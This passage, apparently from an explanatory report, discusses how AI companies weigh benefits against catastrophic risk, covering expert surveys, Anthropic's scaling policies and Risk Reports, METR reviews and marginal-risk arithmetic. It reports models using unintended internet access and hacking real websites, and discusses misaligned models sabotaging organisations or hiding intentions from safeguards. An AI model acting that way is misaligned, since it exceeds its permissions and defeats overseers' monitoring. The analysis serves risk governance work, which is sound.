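All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. The main alternative is to ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk considered, the experts estimated on average at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were.

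| Risk | No new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 22% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 17% | 7% |

These are probabilities of catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. The experts could also count harms that are hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Adding the percentages would be wrong because one event could fall under several headings. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

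Forecasters gave much lower probabilities for a much worse outcome. In tournaments that defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%.

Whether a 3% risk of extinction is acceptable depends heavily on the choice of model. If society faced the whole risk at once and AI brought 10% growth without lengthening lives, the highest acceptable risk in Jones would be 4.9% with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. The 3% risk would therefore be acceptable only in the first case. If AI also halved the death rate, the risk would be well within the limit in both cases.

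A forecast of this kind also depends on the precautions the forecasters expect people to take. If they think the risk is only 3% because governments will step in or developers will delay a dangerous system, the figure can't justify going ahead without those precautions.

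## AI companies: weighing benefits against catastrophic risk in practice

Jones and Bostrom could assume a probability of disaster and work out the consequences. A company deciding whether to train or release a more powerful AI model has no agreed figure to use, and its rivals are making similar decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful example because it writes down how it weighs benefits against risks. Under its policy, Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below an acceptable level, but since February 2026 it has considered whether the benefits justify the risk.

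### From acceptable risk to net benefit

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept "risks below acceptable levels". The policy listed abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model. If it could not protect the model from theft, it would delete the model. Anthropic had considered benefits when it set these standards, but a model's benefits could not excuse a failure to meet them.

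Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival reached one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

The reasoning in that footnote became central in version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". It still recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but says it cannot commit to meeting all its recommendations alone. Instead, it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with a "risk-benefit determination" explaining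 whether the benefits justify the risks. In 2016, by contrast, Congress removed cost from the EPA's test for unreasonable risk.

### Grades for risk, words for benefit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and graded four dangers.

| Danger | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
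| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| People use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| People use AI to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not define these grades as probabilities, and someone might reasonably use "very low" for either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. Among 8 billion people, the first chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths and the second to 800,000. At $10 million a life, those are expected losses of $80 billion and $8 trillion, so a benefit that easily justified the first risk could fall far short of justifying the second.

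Anthropic described the benefits in words and counted only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. It promotes especially useful applications, for example by giving nonprofits discounts of 70–75% and building research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. It also develops safety methods, makes them cheap enough for rivals to copy, and informs governments and the public about AI. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but did not measure the benefits and risks in common units.

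That claim is fairly modest if the risks are low, and Anthropic said it might need to discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rose. But the test leaves out an effect that could outweigh everything it includes. Anthropic acknowledged that its progress may help other developers build dangerous systems sooner, because they can train on Claude's answers, learn from leaks or attract investors by pointing to Anthropic's success. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, though it might also reduce some risks, for instance by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. The company said the overall effect was not obvious and called it a meaningful caveat to its conclusions.

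The test also covers few alternatives. Anthropic considered what the world would lose if it stopped being a leading AI company, but it could also delay one model by six months or offer it to fewer customers. A short delay might reduce the risk while losing few of the listed benefits. The Fifth Circuit rejected the EPA's asbestos ban largely because the agency had skipped such intermediate options.

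Anthropic uses cost-benefit arguments in practice. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing one, but it was not slowing development in general.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still thought its models passed the cost-benefit test, but said this could change.

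The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the argument behind the new grade in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's separate claims implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The higher grade therefore works as a small allowance for the chance that the claims are wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with the grade but doubts several of the claims. Anthropic relied partly on noticing misbehaviour in its records, yet in one set of tests its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. They hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

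Anthropic had also listed eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely or that the company would catch the problem. Mowshowitz objects that addressing these eight dangers gives little assurance about dangers people have not thought of. The scientists who modelled ozone loss made a similar mistake when they left out the chemistry on polar clouds.

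The August report also showed that safeguards can fail for ordinary reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025, so they must have been off for some users in February 2026, when the company listed them among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" grade. The gap is not evidence that any contractor tried to make a weapon.

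### METR and the factor of two

Anthropic's grade for automated research drew the most detailed outside criticism. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that the February report did not adequately support the grade of "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to settle the question. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if it had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, up to 17% of its staff might have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

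By August the argument was about a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

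METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra also reports that early that month, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

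Under the 2026 policy, once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and omits important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The policy therefore still caps risk, but only while Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors.

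Outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. This is a sensible precaution if acceleration is dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

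### How every company can be right

Anthropic defends its move away from a fixed ceiling as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

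The argument relies on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world 100,000 billion, in any currency. The first company to sell a certain kind of AI creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each further company adds 0.2 percentage points. The first company brings benefits worth 3,000 billion, and each further one adds 500 billion. The money figures in the table are in billions.

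| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Benefit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 10,800 | 5,000 | −5,800 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10,600 | 4,500 | −6,100 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10,000 | 3,000 | −7,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five companies can truthfully say that if it left, the world would avoid only 200 billion in expected harm and lose 500 billion in benefits. Each therefore passes its own net-benefit test by 300 billion, and a single company that left for reasons of conscience would make the world worse off by that amount. Yet if all five stopped, the world would be 5,800 billion better off. The five marginal risks add up to only 1 percentage point, and no company's calculation includes the other 9.8 points of risk.

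The marginal-risk argument can therefore be correct and still a poor guide to whether the industry should continue. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that, ideally, third parties would govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because it bound nearly every country that made or used CFCs. In the February report, Anthropic also graded the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the invented example, this second measure would give 10.8%, and none of the five companies could call its risk low.

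The argument also assumes that a company's presence does not change what its rivals do. In the example, each company's benefits exceed its expected harm by 300 billion. If one company makes the others race faster, and this adds more than 0.3 percentage points to the total risk beyond what the company creates itself, the world would be better off without it. If its safety methods spread and lower the others' risk, the case for staying becomes stronger. Whether a company should stay might therefore depend on the acceleration that Anthropic could not quantify.

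Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. Normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must also explicitly approve the report. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on the argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but the people who approve it are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

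A critic might answer that the old ceiling was more valuable because it bound the company before it knew how expensive compliance would be. In a related complaint, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it without apparent harm. A supporter can reply that a promise is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and that the 2025 footnote had already allowed for this. Anthropic is more candid in the new policy about what it will do, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

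### Ceilings and offsets in other rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI handle the same problem differently. Independent experts drafted the EU code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

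| Rules | Main condition for going ahead | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A rival reaches the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company judges that the benefits justify the risks | The condition itself weighs benefits and may take rivals' risks into account |
| OpenAI | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
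| Google DeepMind | A safety case shows that the risks are manageable | No set exception, but the company notes that some safeguards do much less good if rivals do not adopt them |
| Meta | The model would not significantly help anyone cause a listed catastrophe | Help that people could already get elsewhere does not count |
| EU code | Each serious risk is acceptable under criteria the developer has set, with a safety margin | No set exception for benefits |

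OpenAI can use its exception only if it confirms what the rival has done, publicly admits that it is relaxing its safeguards, keeps them stronger than the rival's, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions prevent the worst kind of race, but the total risk can stay high because, if one company releases a dangerous system, each of the others can follow with slightly better protection.

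Meta's definition of danger includes marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing resources. This is reasonable when a model only repeats what is in a library, but less reasonable when the existing help comes from another company's dangerous model. Meta also says it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release its models.

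The EU code comes closest to setting a ceiling on risk, since developers may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. But developers write the criteria themselves, and neither the code nor any of the companies' frameworks states a maximum probability of catastrophe. Without that number, a ceiling is about as hard to check as a grade of "low".

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, considered numerical limits on risk. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a certain number of percentage points. They like this approach because it directly defines how much risk is too much, whereas a limit on a model's abilities is only a substitute. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate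 the risk reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose a risk limit, use it to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and base most decisions on tests for those abilities. They think regulators should eventually set the risk limits, as regulators in some other industries already do.

### Putting a number on the risk

There is still no agreed method for estimating the probability of these catastrophes. One approach is to break the risk into parts that are easier to judge. According to Mowshowitz, the August report divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds, and defines each risk as the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

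The parts of a risk estimate are also connected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 10% chance that safeguards then fail. The chance of disaster is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is far better at hiding its intentions than anyone thinks. In that case, the two figures rise to 20% and 90%, and the chance of disaster is 18%. The overall chance is then (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 18%), or about 1%, ten times the first estimate. An analyst who averaged each figure separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.27%, which is too low because the same hidden ability raises both figures together. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of dependence. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it says many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

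Another approach is to estimate risk from test results. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked them to use it to estimate the probability of real harm. The researchers called the method promising but described their work as a pilot study. The method is better suited to cyberattacks, which have many past examples, than to a model escaping human control.

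Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they may not provide an independent estimate of AI risk because some would rather not cover it. Many AI losses could share one cause, as asbestos claims did. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

A premium would also leave out most of the expected harm from a rare catastrophe, because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. If there is a 0.1% chance of a loss of 1 trillion, the expected loss is 1 billion. An insurer whose policy is capped at 1 billion expects to pay only 1 million, so even an accurate premium would reflect only a thousandth of the expected harm.
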